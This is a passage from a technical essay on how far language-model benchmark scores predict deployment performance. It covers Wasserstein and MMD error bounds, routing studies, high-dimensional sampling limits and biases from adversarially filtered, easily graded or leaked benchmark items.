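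The cleanest test changes only how a problem's quantities are written. In *Same Quantity, Different Answer*, Atta-Duncan (2026) generated 3,600 problems with exact answers and rewrote them, replacing decimals with fractions, digits with words, meters with centimeters and so on. Five open-weight systems answered all 8,600 prompts. Writing small numbers as words made almost no difference for any system. Converting units reduced Mistral Small 4's accuracy from 98.0 to 69.9 percent, and 265 of its answers were wrong by an exact power of ten.

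An average over a thousand pairs is stronger evidence about L than any one pair. If the converted prompts were on average 0.05 from the originals in some embedding, a 28.1-point drop would mean L had to be at least 0.281 / 0.05, or 5.6. The same model's near-zero change on number words doesn't lower that bound, because L depends on the direction in which the score changes fastest.

Some of the roughness came from the grading. Atta-Duncan's strict answer parser rejected scientific notation written with a multiplication sign, such as "8.23 × 10³", which a user would have accepted. All five systems therefore appeared to do very badly on those problems until a fixed set of corrections recovered most of the answers. An evaluator who finds a sharp drop in f should read some of the failed answers before blaming the model.

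### Neighbors that predict success

If scores vary smoothly, a model's scores on similar prompts should predict its score on a new one. Companies that route each query to one of several models depend on this. The simplest router, k-nearest neighbors, finds the k graded prompts most similar to the query, averages each model's scores on them and picks the model with the highest average. *Rethinking Predictive LLM Routing* (Li, 2025) found that this method matched or beat much more elaborate routers, and attributed its success to locality, meaning that similar queries tend to favor the same models.

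Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared 21 routers on five benchmarks in *The Routing Plateau*. Nearest neighbors was among the leaders on all five. But even the best router scored 10 to 30 points below an oracle that always picks a model with a correct answer when there is one. Lucky answers could inflate the oracle's score, so they relabeled one benchmark by majority vote over ten answers, and about 93 percent of the gap remained. Ten times more training data, a larger encoder and fine-tuning together added only 1.24 points. Lu and colleagues conclude that routers mostly learn which models are strong overall and learn little about individual queries. A router can learn which models are strong overall even if f varies sharply between similar prompts.

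The most direct test of smoothness comes from Torti, Rimoldi and colleagues (2026) in *Embedding Geometry Shapes LLM Routing*. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the fraction of models that solved it, using 11 models on the RouterBench prompt collection and 13 on SPROUT. They compared each prompt's difficulty with that of its ten nearest neighbors on the same topic and with that of the topic as a whole.

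| Average difference in the fraction of models that solve the prompt | Ten nearest neighbors | Random prompts on the same topic | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| RouterBench | 0.246 | 0.257 | 4% |
| SPROUT | 0.186 | 0.247 | 25% |

On RouterBench, then, closeness within a topic barely predicts similarity in difficulty. Chance accounts for part of the values in both columns, since each model answered each prompt only once. If 11 models each had an even chance of answering two identical prompts correctly, the fractions of models that got each prompt right would still differ by 0.17 on average. The true reduction is therefore probably larger than the table shows, but on RouterBench it would have to be several times larger to be of much use. Torti and colleagues point out that the SPROUT result may also reflect subtopics that the labels don't record.

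The embedding captures differences in scores between topics better than within them. About 95 percent of a prompt's 100 nearest neighbors came from the same source benchmark, and looking up the best model for each benchmark or topic was competitive with the more complex routers. Scores look smooth between topics because the embedding sorts prompts into groups with different average success rates.

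Similar prompts are a poor guide to how models compare on unfamiliar tasks. When Torti and colleagues removed a prompt's whole source benchmark from the training data, most of the prompt's nearest neighbors came from a single other benchmark, which was rarely the one that best predicted how the models compared. Nearest-neighbor routing then did no better than always using the best single model. Test prompts taken from existing benchmarks have the same problem if users bring a kind of task that none of those benchmarks covers.

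### What to measure distance with

Torti and colleagues then replaced the text embedding with a *hidden state*, the internal numbers a language model computes while reading the prompt. The neighbors now usually shared the new prompt's answer format, multiple-choice or free-form, and the squared error in predicting scores on unfamiliar tasks fell by 14 percent on RouterBench and 22 percent on SPROUT. The models and prompts were the same, so the improvement came entirely from the new distance measure.

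The bound depends heavily on the scale of one feature relative to another, because a single L has to cover every feature. Rescaling all the distances together doesn't change it. Suppose a model succeeds on 90 percent of ordinary prompts and 60 percent of those that need a unit conversion, and the evaluator's embedding puts the two kinds only 0.05 apart. L is then at least 0.3 / 0.05, or 6. If conversions make up 10 percent of the test and 30 percent of the traffic, this mismatch adds 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01 to W1. With L = 6, that adds 6 points to the bound, which equals the error the mismatch causes. But a mismatch in topic that adds 0.1 to W1 would add another 60 points, even if topic hardly affects the score.

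The evaluator could instead record unit conversion as a separate covariate, with a distance of 1 between yes and no, which lowers the slope for conversions to 0.3. If the slope for topic is also at most 0.3, the topic mismatch adds at most 3 points, and the conversion mismatch still adds 6. Leaving unit conversion out would also allow a small L, but the mismatch in conversions would then be part of η, where the evaluator can't see it.

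A task taxonomy is the coarsest choice. All prompts in a category are at distance zero from one another, f becomes the category's average success rate, and every difference within the category goes into η. A general text embedding records far more, so η should be smaller, but much of what it records has no effect on scores, and it may barely register a typo or a changed unit that does. (Its hundreds of coordinates also make W1 larger for a given number of test prompts.)

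*Coresets Before Score Sets* (Yao, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) adds information about difficulty by embedding each benchmark prompt together with its reference answer, unit tests or other grading material. This works for shortening a benchmark because every item has such material. Most live requests have none, so an evaluator couldn't embed them the same way to compare them with the test prompts.

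A compromise is to describe each prompt by ratings of what it demands. *Scales++* (Bean, Seedat and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to rate, from 0 to 5, how much each item requires of 16 abilities and kinds of knowledge, such as logical reasoning or social science. The ratings need only the item's text, so a model could rate live requests too. To predict scores on untested items, the paper fits a logistic curve of success against each demand. These curves are smooth by construction. If they also describe the model well, L is modest, and whatever the 16 ratings miss (a typo, for example) is part of η.

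The last option is to learn the features from the answers of past models. Item response theory, which comes from educational testing, estimates each question's difficulty and how sharply it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. Two questions are then close if they were similarly hard for past models, which is nearly what a small L requires. But L may not be small for models other than those that supplied the answers. Bean and colleagues call it a fragile assumption that future models will share their predecessors' failure patterns. The refusals by Claude Opus 4.6 show how this assumption can fail, because two problems that were equally hard for older models get very different scores if the new model refuses one of them. Learned features also require answers from many models. Yao and colleagues found the features unstable with answers from only 18 models, whereas tinyBenchmarks, a well-known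 example of the approach, used 319.

*EffiEval* (Wang, Ying and colleagues, 2025) needs just one model, because it describes each question by the neurons that contribute most to that model's answer. Questions chosen this way also ranked other models reliably. That is some reassurance about new models, but the bound is about scores, and an error that shifted every score by ten points would not change the ranking.

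### The difference between two models

A company deciding whether to replace one model with another needs the difference in their scores to be smooth. The L of this difference could be as large as the sum of the two models' constants, but Wang's measurements suggest it is often smaller, because the same questions tend to be hard for models of similar overall ability. For models that score around 80 percent, Wang's rules of thumb imply that one model's expected score varies between questions with a standard deviation of about 28 points. On MATH500, the standard deviation for the difference between two models is typically below 18 points.

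The difference between two models' scores can have a narrower range than the scores themselves and still change sharply between similar prompts, because some changes to a prompt affect only one of the models. In the program-prediction experiment, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro were tied at 99 percent on the original inputs and about 20 points apart on the altered ones, so the difference changed as sharply as GPT-5.2's own score. Romanou and colleagues found that a single type of change to the prompts reordered six open-weight models in 63 percent of cases. The routing results also suggest that these differences don't vary smoothly, since a router has to predict them and mostly fails on individual queries.

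When two models are closely related, there is a stronger case that the difference between their scores varies smoothly between similar prompts. Wang compared two training runs that began from the same checkpoint, a saved version of a model, on software-engineering tasks. The noise from the choice of tasks was only about a sixth of the noise from randomness in the models' answers. So a company updating its model can expect the score difference to carry over to its traffic more reliably than a company choosing between rival vendors can.

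### Estimating L from graded prompts

An evaluator can estimate L by running the model several times on each prompt in a set, computing each prompt's success rate, and dividing the difference in success rates by the distance for every pair. The set should exclude prompts used to choose or tune the metric, because tuning a metric to make these slopes small on certain prompts will make scores look smoother there than elsewhere. Randomly drawn pairs are rarely close together, so the evaluator should also create close pairs by adding typos, converting units or pushing a document just past the model's input limit.

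Noise can make the largest measured slope far too big. With ten runs each, two prompts with a true success rate of 50 percent will differ by about 18 points on average by chance. At a distance of 0.05, that gives an apparent slope of 3.5. Two hundred prompts make 19,900 pairs, and much of the steepest pair's slope is likely to be due to chance. It's better to use the first runs only to find the steepest pairs, then rerun those pairs and keep only the new results. If a pair 0.2 apart has success rates of 0.1 and 0.9 on 100 new runs each, the gap is at least 0.72 with about 95 percent confidence, so L is at least 3.6.

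These repeats would be inefficient if the evaluator only wanted to measure an average score. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) ran 16 models five times on each of 99 programming problems and calculated that unlimited repetition would narrow the median model's confidence interval by 14 percent. Most of the variation was between problems, so new problems helped more. Repeats are more useful for measuring a slope, because the evaluator needs a fairly accurate success rate at both ends.

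Even if success rates are measured perfectly, the largest slope in the sample is only a lower limit on L, because the untested prompts may include a steeper pair. If 1 percent of requests are of a kind the model handles badly, 200 randomly drawn prompts will include none of them about 13 percent of the time. Measured slopes can therefore show that a bound is useless, but they can't prove that it holds. Suppose the test score is 70 percent, the company needs 60 percent, and W1 is 0.5. If we ignore noise and hidden features, the bound guarantees 60 percent only if L is at most 0.2, and one confirmed slope of 3.6 rules that out.

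The evaluator could then allow exceptions to the Lipschitz condition. Suppose the transport plan matches requests with test prompts, and the condition holds with a modest L for all but a share s of the matched mass. Success rates within a pair can differ by at most 1, so the proof in the previous section gives an error of at most L · W1 + s. With L = 0.2, W1 = 0.5 and s = 0.02, the error is at most 12 percentage points. To estimate s, the evaluator would draw requests at random from the traffic, run the model repeatedly on each request and its matched test prompt, and count the violations. If 150 such pairs contained none, s would be below about 2 percent with 95 percent confidence.

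But an evaluator who can grade 150 randomly drawn requests can average their scores, which gives a standard error of about four points even with one run per request. Estimating L and s is useful mainly for later models that the company can't test on real requests, and only if those models' scores are no rougher than the measured model's.

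## What many dimensions do to the bound

The bound L · W1 is loose when W1 is large, even if L is small. Text embeddings commonly have between 384 and 3,072 coordinates, according to *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026). If requests really spread out in that many dimensions, W1 is large for every set of a few hundred prompts an evaluator could choose.

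### How close K prompts can get

Suppose the traffic evenly fills a d-dimensional ball of diameter 1, so that no two requests are more than 1 apart. Each request must move at least as far as its nearest test prompt, so W1 is at least the average distance from a request to its nearest prompt.

A small ball of radius r around one prompt takes up a share (2r)^d of the large ball's volume. K such balls can contain all the traffic only if K(2r)^d is at least 1, which means that r is at least ½K^(−1/d). The best imaginable arrangement would divide the traffic into K balls of exactly this radius with a prompt at the center of each. The average distance to the center of a d-dimensional ball is d/(d + 1) times its radius, so

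W1(Q, S) ≥ d / (2(d + 1)) · K^(−1/d)

for any K prompts with any weights. In two or more dimensions balls can't fill a space without gaps, so the true minimum is somewhat larger. The table shows this limit for 400 prompts.

| Dimensions | W1 is at least | Prompts needed to halve the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0006 | 800 |
| 2 | 0.017 | 1,600 |
| 5 | 0.13 | 12,800 |
| 10 | 0.25 | about 410,000 |
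| 20 | 0.35 | about 420 million |
| 768 | 0.495 | about 10^234 |

In d dimensions, halving the distance takes 2^d times as many prompts, or about 1,000 times as many at d = 10 and a million at d = 20. In 768 dimensions, the average distance from the traffic to a single prompt at its center is 0.499, and adding another 399 prompts reduces this by less than 1 percent at best.

The rate K^(−1/d) holds for many distributions besides the uniform one on a ball, which matters because real traffic isn't uniform. The rate comes from quantization theory, the study of how well a few points can represent a distribution. Paul Zador studied the problem in his 1960s doctoral thesis, and Graf and Luschgy gave the first complete proof in 2000. *Zador Theorem for optimal quantization with respect to Bregman divergences* (Boutoille and Pagès, 2026) restates their result. If the distribution has a density and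 not too much mass far out, the smallest possible average distance, multiplied by K^(1/d), approaches a positive constant as K grows. The shape of the distribution affects the constant but not the exponent.

In more than two dimensions, a random sample of the traffic does about as well as prompts chosen to minimize the distance. Fournier and Guillin (2013), in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*, proved that the expected W1 distance between the traffic and a random sample of K requests shrinks at least as fast as K^(−1/2) in one dimension, K^(−1/2) times a logarithm in two, and K^(−1/d) in three or more. An example shows why it can't shrink faster than K^(−1/d). If you divide the traffic into 400 cells of equal mass and draw 400 requests at random, about 37 percent of the cells will receive none, and the requests in those cells have to move to a prompt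 in another cell.

Optimizing the choice of prompts, rather than sampling them at random, improves the rate at which the Wasserstein distance to the traffic shrinks as prompts are added only in one or two dimensions. If length is the only covariate and the traffic is spread uniformly over it, 400 evenly spaced prompts are 0.0006 from the traffic, while 400 random ones are on average 0.016 away, about 25 times as far.

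These rates describe large K. With a few hundred prompts in 20 dimensions, a selection can still be moderately closer to the traffic than a random sample is, by favoring prompts near the middle of the traffic. But if unusual requests are harder for the model, a test that favors typical ones will overstate the model's success rate.

### One response function or all of them

Unlike these limits, the error of an ordinary random sample does not depend on the number of dimensions. If every answer passes or fails and the model's overall pass rate is p, a single outcome has variance p(1 − p), which is at most ¼. The standard error of the average over K random requests is therefore at most 0.5/√K. For 400 requests, that bound is 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points. The standard error includes the randomness of the model's answers, and halving it takes four times as many requests.

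The Wasserstein bound for the same 400 requests is much worse. In 20 dimensions it is at least 35 points if L is 1, the smallest slope at which a model could go from always right at one edge of the traffic to always wrong at the opposite edge.

Both figures are correct. The 2.5 points apply to one response function that was fixed before the draw, while W1 covers the worst Lipschitz function for the sample that the evaluator actually drew. In symbols, for any fixed f with values between 0 and 1,

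E |A(Q) − A(S)| ≤ 0.5/√K,

but if we may choose f after seeing S, the expected error is E[max over f of |A(Q) − A(S)|] = L · E[W1(Q, S)], which shrinks only like K^(−1/d).

In one such worst case, a model's success rate on prompt x is 1 − g(x), where g(x) is the distance from x to the nearest test prompt. The function g has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and equals zero on every test prompt. The model would therefore score 100 percent on the test but, in the 20-dimensional example, at most about 65 percent in deployment. A model trained on the test prompts might behave a little like this. Otherwise, there is no reason to expect a model to do best on exactly the 400 requests that an evaluator happened to draw.

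A loose bound therefore doesn't indicate whether the error is large or small. The 2.5-point figure holds only if the prompts were drawn at random from the traffic, so an evaluator who picked them by hand has only the Wasserstein bound.

In *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures*, Weed and Bach (2017) note that in numerical integration, no choice of K points and weights converges essentially faster than simple random sampling for the worst Lipschitz function, as long as the distribution is regular enough. But they also note that better methods than random sampling exist for a single function.

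An evaluator with access to logs can improve on a simple random sample by stratifying, which means dividing the logged requests into K equally large groups of neighbors and testing one randomly drawn request from each group. The average score is then unbiased for any response function. Its standard error is never larger than that of a simple random sample of the same size, and it is smaller if the group averages differ. Bouyamourn describes Wasserstein selection as a form of stratification in which the data determine the strata. But the gain from stratifying will usually shrink as the number of dimensions grows, because requests in the same group are then hardly closer to each other than to requests in other groups.

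Matching on embeddings can also work without a useful guarantee. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) uses human grades of an older model's answers to estimate how good a newer model's answers are. It embeds both sets of prompts and answers, then weights the old answers so that their distribution is as close as possible, in Wasserstein distance, to that of the new ones. A language model grades all the answers, and the weighted average of its errors on the old answers is used to correct its average grade for the new ones. This was more accurate than the alternatives on synthetic data and on real evaluation tasks. The method only has to transfer the grader's errors, which for a good grader are smaller than the scores themselves and may vary less.

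### Intrinsic dimension

Requests embedded with 768 coordinates may vary in fewer than 768 directions. The number of directions in which they vary is their *intrinsic dimension*, and Weed and Bach proved that the convergence rate of W1 depends on a version of this number. If all requests lay along a curve, for example, they would be one-dimensional, and 400 prompts spaced along the curve could be close to all of them. Data that lie only approximately on a low-dimensional surface also converge at the faster low-dimensional rate, until there are enough points for the average distance to approach the data's spread around the surface.

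*Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (Tsukagoshi and Sasano, 2025) estimated the intrinsic dimension of 10,000 Wikipedia texts by comparing each text's distance to its nearest neighbor with its distance to the second nearest. In many dimensions, the second neighbor is barely farther away than the first. Some of the embedding models take an instruction along with the text, and the estimates depended on the instruction.

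| Embedding model | Coordinates | Clustering instruction | Classification instruction | Search-query instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-Qwen2 | 3,584 | 10.8 | 22.0 | 31.9 |
| E5-mistral | 4,096 | 13.0 | 22.3 | 51.4 |
| SFR-2 | 4,096 | 16.3 | 37.0 | 81.4 |

All these values are far below the number of coordinates but still too high for a useful worst-case bound. Even at 10.8 dimensions, halving the distance takes about 1,800 times as many prompts. Wikipedia passages also differ from chatbot requests, and *Unveiling Intrinsic Dimension of Texts* (2025) warns that such estimates depend on the embedding model and that different estimators make different assumptions. An evaluator would therefore have to measure the dimension of the actual traffic.

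Rewordings of a single text already vary in many directions. In *Understanding Private Evolution as Learning-Augmented Clustering* (2026), language models generated variations of texts from PubMed, a database of medical papers. In an embedding with 768 coordinates, the variations by Llama 3.2 1B had an estimated dimension between 4 and 32, depending on how much randomness the model used.

The bound can be smaller than these numbers when the traffic is clustered. Suppose the traffic consists of 20 topics, each inside a ball of radius 0.05. If an evaluator draws prompts from each topic in exact proportion to its share of the traffic, no request has to be matched to a prompt outside its topic, so W1 is at most 0.1 in any number of dimensions. With L = 1, that limits the bias to 10 points. Weed and Bach show that when data is clustered, the distance between a random sample and the full distribution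 also shrinks at a rate of 1/√K at first, because most of that distance comes from errors in the clusters' shares. Reducing the bound much below 10 points would require covering the inside of each topic, where the distance shrinks at the slow rate again.

### Fewer covariates

An evaluator can also reduce the number of dimensions by keeping only a few covariates. Tsukagoshi and Sasano found that the first eight coordinates of gte-Qwen2 or SFR-2 embeddings worked almost as well as the full embeddings for classifying texts, for example by whether a review was positive or a comment toxic. The cut hurt search and fine judgments of similarity more. But information that is enough to recognize a toxic comment may not be enough to predict whether a model will solve a problem.

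The bound is already loose in eight dimensions. If the traffic evenly fills an eight-dimensional ball of diameter 1, any set of 400 prompts has a Wasserstein distance of at least 0.21 from it. With L = 1, the bound is then at least 21 points. It can be below the 2.5-point error of a random sample of 400 prompts only in one or two dimensions.

Dropping features from the embedding makes them hidden features, so the distance along them moves from W1 to η. Suppose an evaluator keeps two coordinates of the 20-dimensional embedding and finds 400 prompts within 0.02 of the traffic on those two. In all 20 coordinates, the same prompts are at least 0.35 from the traffic. Since W1 and η together can't be smaller than the full distance, η must be at least 0.33. If the same L applies to every feature, dropping the 18 coordinates doesn't tighten the bound.

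The reduction helps if scores depend mostly on the features that remain. Let Lx be the Lipschitz constant for the covariates that the evaluator keeps and Lu the constant for those dropped. The proof of the original bound then gives

|A(Q) − A(S)| ≤ Lx · W1(Q_X, S_X) + Lu · η.

With Lx = 1, Lu = 0.1 and η = 0.5, the bias is at most 0.02 + 0.05, or 7 points. If Lu is instead 0.5, the bound rises to 27 points. The evaluator needs graded prompts to tell which value of Lu is right.

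The requirement in Bouyamourn's simulations that covariates explain about half of the variation is a rougher version of the same condition. Bouyamourn notes that random sampling has the best worst-case performance when there is no prior information about the sites.

### Measuring the distance from samples

So far we have treated Q as known, but in practice an evaluator measures the distance from the test set to a sample of logged requests. This distance is positive even if the test set is itself a random sample of the same traffic. In the 20-dimensional ball, a new request is on average at least 0.35 from the nearest of 400 test prompts, so the measured W1 also averages at least 0.35, however large the log is.

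Suppose a benchmark of 400 prompts has a measured distance of 0.45 from the traffic, and 400 requests drawn at random from the logs have a distance of 0.43 from the remaining logs. The benchmark is then only slightly farther from the traffic than a sample of the traffic itself. The evaluator should repeat the draw many times and report the average distance as a baseline next to the benchmark's. Each draw must contain as many requests as the benchmark has prompts, because W1 depends on the sample size.

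The distance between a random sample and the traffic varies little from draw to draw. Weed and Bach proved that, for traffic with a diameter of 1, the distance for a random sample of size K exceeds its expected value by t or more with a probability of at most exp(−2Kt²). For K = 400 and t = 0.1, that is about 0.03 percent, so a benchmark of that size is very unlikely to be 0.1 above the baseline by chance. But a distance only 0.02 above the baseline doesn't limit the bias to 2 points, because the worst-case bound uses the full distance.

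If the evaluator fixes the test set before drawing the log sample, the measured distance is on average too large. Averaging the best transport plans for many log samples gives a valid plan for the whole traffic, and the best plan for the whole traffic moves prompts no farther on average than this one. L times the average measured distance is therefore a valid bound.

If the evaluator chose the prompts to be close to the same log sample used to measure the distance, the measured distance can be far too small. In the extreme case, the evaluator copies 400 logged requests into the test and measures the test's distance to those 400 requests, so the result is zero. The evaluator should therefore select prompts with one part of the logs and measure the distance with another.

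Published formulas can't replace the measurement. Fournier (2022), in *Convergence of the empirical measure in expected Wasserstein distance*, calculated explicit upper limits for random samples. For a 20-dimensional ball of diameter 1, the limit is 6 · K^(−1/20), which is 4.4 at K = 400, although the Wasserstein distance there can't exceed 1. The limit falls below 1 only when K exceeds 6^20, or nearly four quadrillion. Fournier estimates that the constants could be up to about 15 times too large.

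### Sliced Wasserstein distance and maximum mean discrepancy

Two other measures of the difference between distributions are easier to estimate. The *sliced Wasserstein distance* projects the requests and test prompts onto a line, computes W1 between the two sets of projected points, and averages the result over all directions of the line. Each W1 is quick to compute because matching points on a line in order, lowest with lowest and so on, minimizes the total distance between matched points.

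For a random sample of K requests from traffic with diameter 1, the expected sliced distance to the traffic is at most 0.5/√K in any number of dimensions, or 0.025 for 400 requests. In 20 dimensions, the ordinary W1 distance between the same 400 requests and the traffic is at least 0.35. A small sliced distance therefore doesn't guarantee a small W1, though a large one does imply a large W1 because projecting points onto a line never moves them farther apart.

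The sliced distance also gives little weight to a mismatch in a single direction. If the test set is a copy of the traffic shifted by 1 unit in one direction, W1 is 1. Most random directions are nearly perpendicular to the shift, so the sliced distance is only about 0.18 in 20 dimensions and 0.03 in 768. If the model's score depends on the shifted direction, the bias can still be as large as L.

Multiplying the sliced distance by L does bound the error for a narrower class of scores. Suppose f(x) is an average, over all directions, of functions that each depend only on x's position along one direction and have a Lipschitz constant of at most L. The one-dimensional bound holds for each function, so it also holds for their average. An evaluator has no particular reason to expect a language model's scores to have this form, and they may not have it if the model fails only when two features occur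 together, such as a long document and a request in a rare language.

*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two prompts are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/2h²), which is 1 for identical prompts and falls toward zero once they are much more than h apart. Let x and x′ be independent requests, and let y and y′ be independent draws from the test set, which may pick the same prompt twice. Then

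MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)].

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is small if requests and test prompts are about as similar to each other as the members of each group are among themselves. With a Gaussian kernel, the expected MMD for a random sample of K requests is at most 1/√K in any number of dimensions, or 0.05 for 400 requests.

Every kernel also defines a norm for functions, written ‖f‖, which is larger for functions that vary more, and infinite for many. The error bound is

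|A(Q) − A(S)| ≤ ‖f‖ · MMD.

The simplest kernel multiplies matching coordinates and adds the results. With this kernel, the MMD is the distance between the two averages, and the bound applies only to scores that are linear in the coordinates. For the company that tested 500 prompts of 220 words each, this MMD is zero, and the error was also zero as long as success fell linearly with length.

With the Gaussian kernel, a score with a single smooth peak of width h and height 1 has a norm of 1, so an MMD of 0.05 limits the error to 5 points. A score with 100 such peaks, all far apart, has a norm of about 10, so the same MMD limits the error only to 50 points. The number of separate peaks that fit into the traffic grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. MMD thus moves the difficulty from estimating the distance to estimating the norm, which an evaluator can't do from a few hundred graded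 prompts. A score that drops suddenly at the model's input limit has an infinite norm, so MMD gives no bound for it.

The next table compares the three measures for a random sample of 400 requests from the 20-dimensional ball. The values are averages over many draws, and the MMD value is on a different scale from the other two.

| Measure | Value for the sample | Scores for which it bounds the error |
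|---|---|---|
| W1 | at least 0.35 | All with Lipschitz constant L |
| Sliced W1 | at most 0.025 | Averages of Lipschitz functions of one direction each |
| MMD, Gaussian kernel | at most 0.05 | Those with a small kernel norm |

The sliced distance and MMD are better suited to detecting that a test set differs from the traffic. An evaluator can pool the test prompts with an equal number of logged requests, repeatedly split the pool at random into two groups, and count how often the groups differ by as much as the original two did. If that almost never happens, the difference is real, but its effect on the score still depends on f.

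## Test prompts that were not randomly sampled

The bound on the forecast error, L · (W1 + η), holds however the evaluator chose the test prompts. But hand-picking tends to increase η, the unobserved term for hidden differences. Bouyamourn (2026), in *Experimental Site Selection Under Directional Distribution Shifts*, the revised version of the site-selection paper, notes that the experiment's own results can't reveal the resulting bias. Even if the test matches the traffic on every recorded covariate, so that W1 is zero, the forecast can still be wrong by tens of points.

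Random sampling is rare. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Only 17.1 percent drew any of their items at random, and 7.0 percent relied on random sampling alone. Criterion sampling, which keeps the items that satisfy some rule, was used at least partly in 46.2 percent. Another 12.3 percent used only convenience sampling, taking whatever data was readily available. Even a random sample may not resemble users' requests, because it comes from a source the benchmark's designers chose, such as a database of academic papers.

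### Items that earlier models failed

Suppose half the requests on every topic are easy and half are hard. An older and a newer model both succeed on 90 percent of the easy requests and 10 percent of the hard ones, so each has a true deployment score of 50 percent. An evaluator takes a pool of prompts that matches this traffic exactly, runs the older model once on each prompt, and keeps only the prompts that model fails. It fails 10 percent of the easy prompts and 90 percent of the hard ones, so nine-tenths of the remaining prompts are hard. The newer model then scores 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.1, or 18 percent, on those prompts.

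The filter affects every topic equally, so the test still matches the traffic exactly on topic, and the whole 32-point error comes from η. Let u be 0 for an easy prompt and 1 for a hard one. Hard prompts make up half of the traffic but 90 percent of the test, so 0.4 of the mass has to move one unit and η is 0.4. The success rate changes by 0.8 per unit of u, which makes the error 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. The evaluator can't detect this error from the scores, because a model that succeeds on 18 percent of all requests would get the same scores.

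Some well-known benchmarks use this kind of filter openly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) tested each submitted question on several frontier models and rejected questions the models could answer. More than 70,000 attempts yielded about 13,000 questions for human review, and the published benchmark has 2,500. The models in the paper scored between 2.7 and 13.4 percent, and Phan and colleagues describe these low scores as "partially by design". The filter suits a benchmark meant to measure progress at the frontier after older tests became too easy. But a score on it doesn't predict performance on deployment traffic, even if that traffic is all graduate-level science.

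A filter's effect also depends on which model is used to filter. Suppose two models each solve half of all prompts, whether one solves a prompt is unrelated to whether the other does, and each model always gets the same result on the same prompt. If an evaluator keeps only the prompts that the first model fails, the first scores zero and the second scores 50 percent, even though they are equally good on the full set.

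Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured a similar effect on 11,990 multiple-choice questions from an exam for Ukrainian judges. Ovcharov wanted to remove questions that a model could answer from the options alone, without seeing the question. Claude Haiku 4.5 got 38.3 percent right under this condition, against 25 percent for random guessing. Ovcharov showed it the options of each item in eight random orders and dropped the items it answered correctly five or more times. On the 8,128 items that remained, Haiku scored 20.4 percent without the questions, but GPT-5.6 still scored 51.5 percent. The filter had removed the shortcuts that Haiku could use and left many that a stronger model could. (Users rarely supply four possible answers with a request, so these shortcuts are a hidden feature that raises test scores but doesn't help in deployment.)

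Filtering can affect comparisons between other models too. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) filtered older language-understanding datasets with a series of models. The stronger the filtering model, the lower every tested model scored. On two of the datasets, the scores were between 35 and 45 percent, a range so narrow that a few questions could change a model's rank.

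Keeping only the items that models fail also raises the share of broken ones. Suppose 5 percent of candidate items are broken so that no valid answer passes, and a model solves 80 percent of the rest. It fails all of the broken items and a fifth of the others, so broken items make up 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.19), or 21 percent, of the filtered test. The starting share can be far higher than 5 percent. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, are broken. Some of the benchmark's automated tests reject valid solutions for lacking details that the prompt never mentions, while others accept incomplete solutions.

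### Items with answers that are easy to check

Benchmark designers also favor questions that a program can grade. In the same review of 445 benchmarks, Bean and colleagues found that 81.3 percent used exact matching for at least part of the scoring. Phan and colleagues banned open-ended questions. Requests with short, verifiable answers may be easier or harder for a model than other requests, and an evaluator can't tell which by testing only those with verifiable answers.

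A random sample loses its main advantage if the evaluator discards requests whose answers are hard to grade. Suppose an evaluator draws 500 logged requests at random but can grade only 300 of the answers, and 80 percent of those are correct. The success rate on all 500 is 48 percent if every ungraded answer is wrong and 88 percent if every one is right. To narrow this range, the evaluator needs either an assumption about the other 200 requests or a grader that can handle them.

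Bean and colleagues point out that students take the AIME without calculators, so its writers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A model's AIME score therefore wouldn't predict how it handles the same kind of problem with larger numbers. The simple arithmetic makes the test easier than the traffic, whereas filtering for questions that models fail makes it harder. A benchmark that reuses exam questions and then filters them this way has both biases, and there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

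Accounting shows how much the form of a task can matter within one subject. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-4 averaged 85.1 percent on four professional certification exams in 2023. On the paper's own benchmark, which includes tasks such as reconciling accounts across several files, the best of nine frontier models in July 2026, Claude Fable 5, met an average of 56.4 percent of the grading criteria. The two percentages measure different things, and experts built traps into the newer tasks, so neither percentage estimates performance on an accounting firm's requests. But an evaluator whose only covariate was "accounting" would treat the two tests as equally close to that firm's traffic.

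A test that is easy to grade may also miss part of what users want. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) studied AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real problems in open-source projects. Four maintainers of those projects reviewed 296 of these changes and decided whether to accept them. They also reviewed a set of human-written changes that their projects had already adopted, and accepted only 68 percent. After adjusting for this inconsistency, METR found that the acceptance rate for AI-written changes was about 24 percentage points below the automated pass rate. Both rates come from the same tasks, so better prompt selection would not have closed the gap. It belongs in δ, the allowance for a difference between the f that the test measures and the f that matters in deployment. METR notes that better prompting or a chance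 to revise might fix many of the rejected changes, and that the newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### Items that leaked into training data

A model may recall the answer to a test item that appeared in its training data. OpenAI reports that SWE-bench Verified had contamination and design problems and no longer gave a meaningful signal about software development. OpenAI doesn't estimate how many points the contamination added to scores.

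If we know what share of the test items leaked into the training data, we can calculate how much the leak raises the score. Suppose a model would solve 60 percent of the items unaided but has memorized the answers to a fifth of them. Its score is 0.8 × 60 + 0.2 × 100, or 68 percent. Prior exposure is a hidden feature that many test items have and most new requests lack. So is any sign by which a model recognizes that it is being tested. Matching on embeddings doesn't correct for prior exposure, because a text has the same embedding whether or not it was in the training data.

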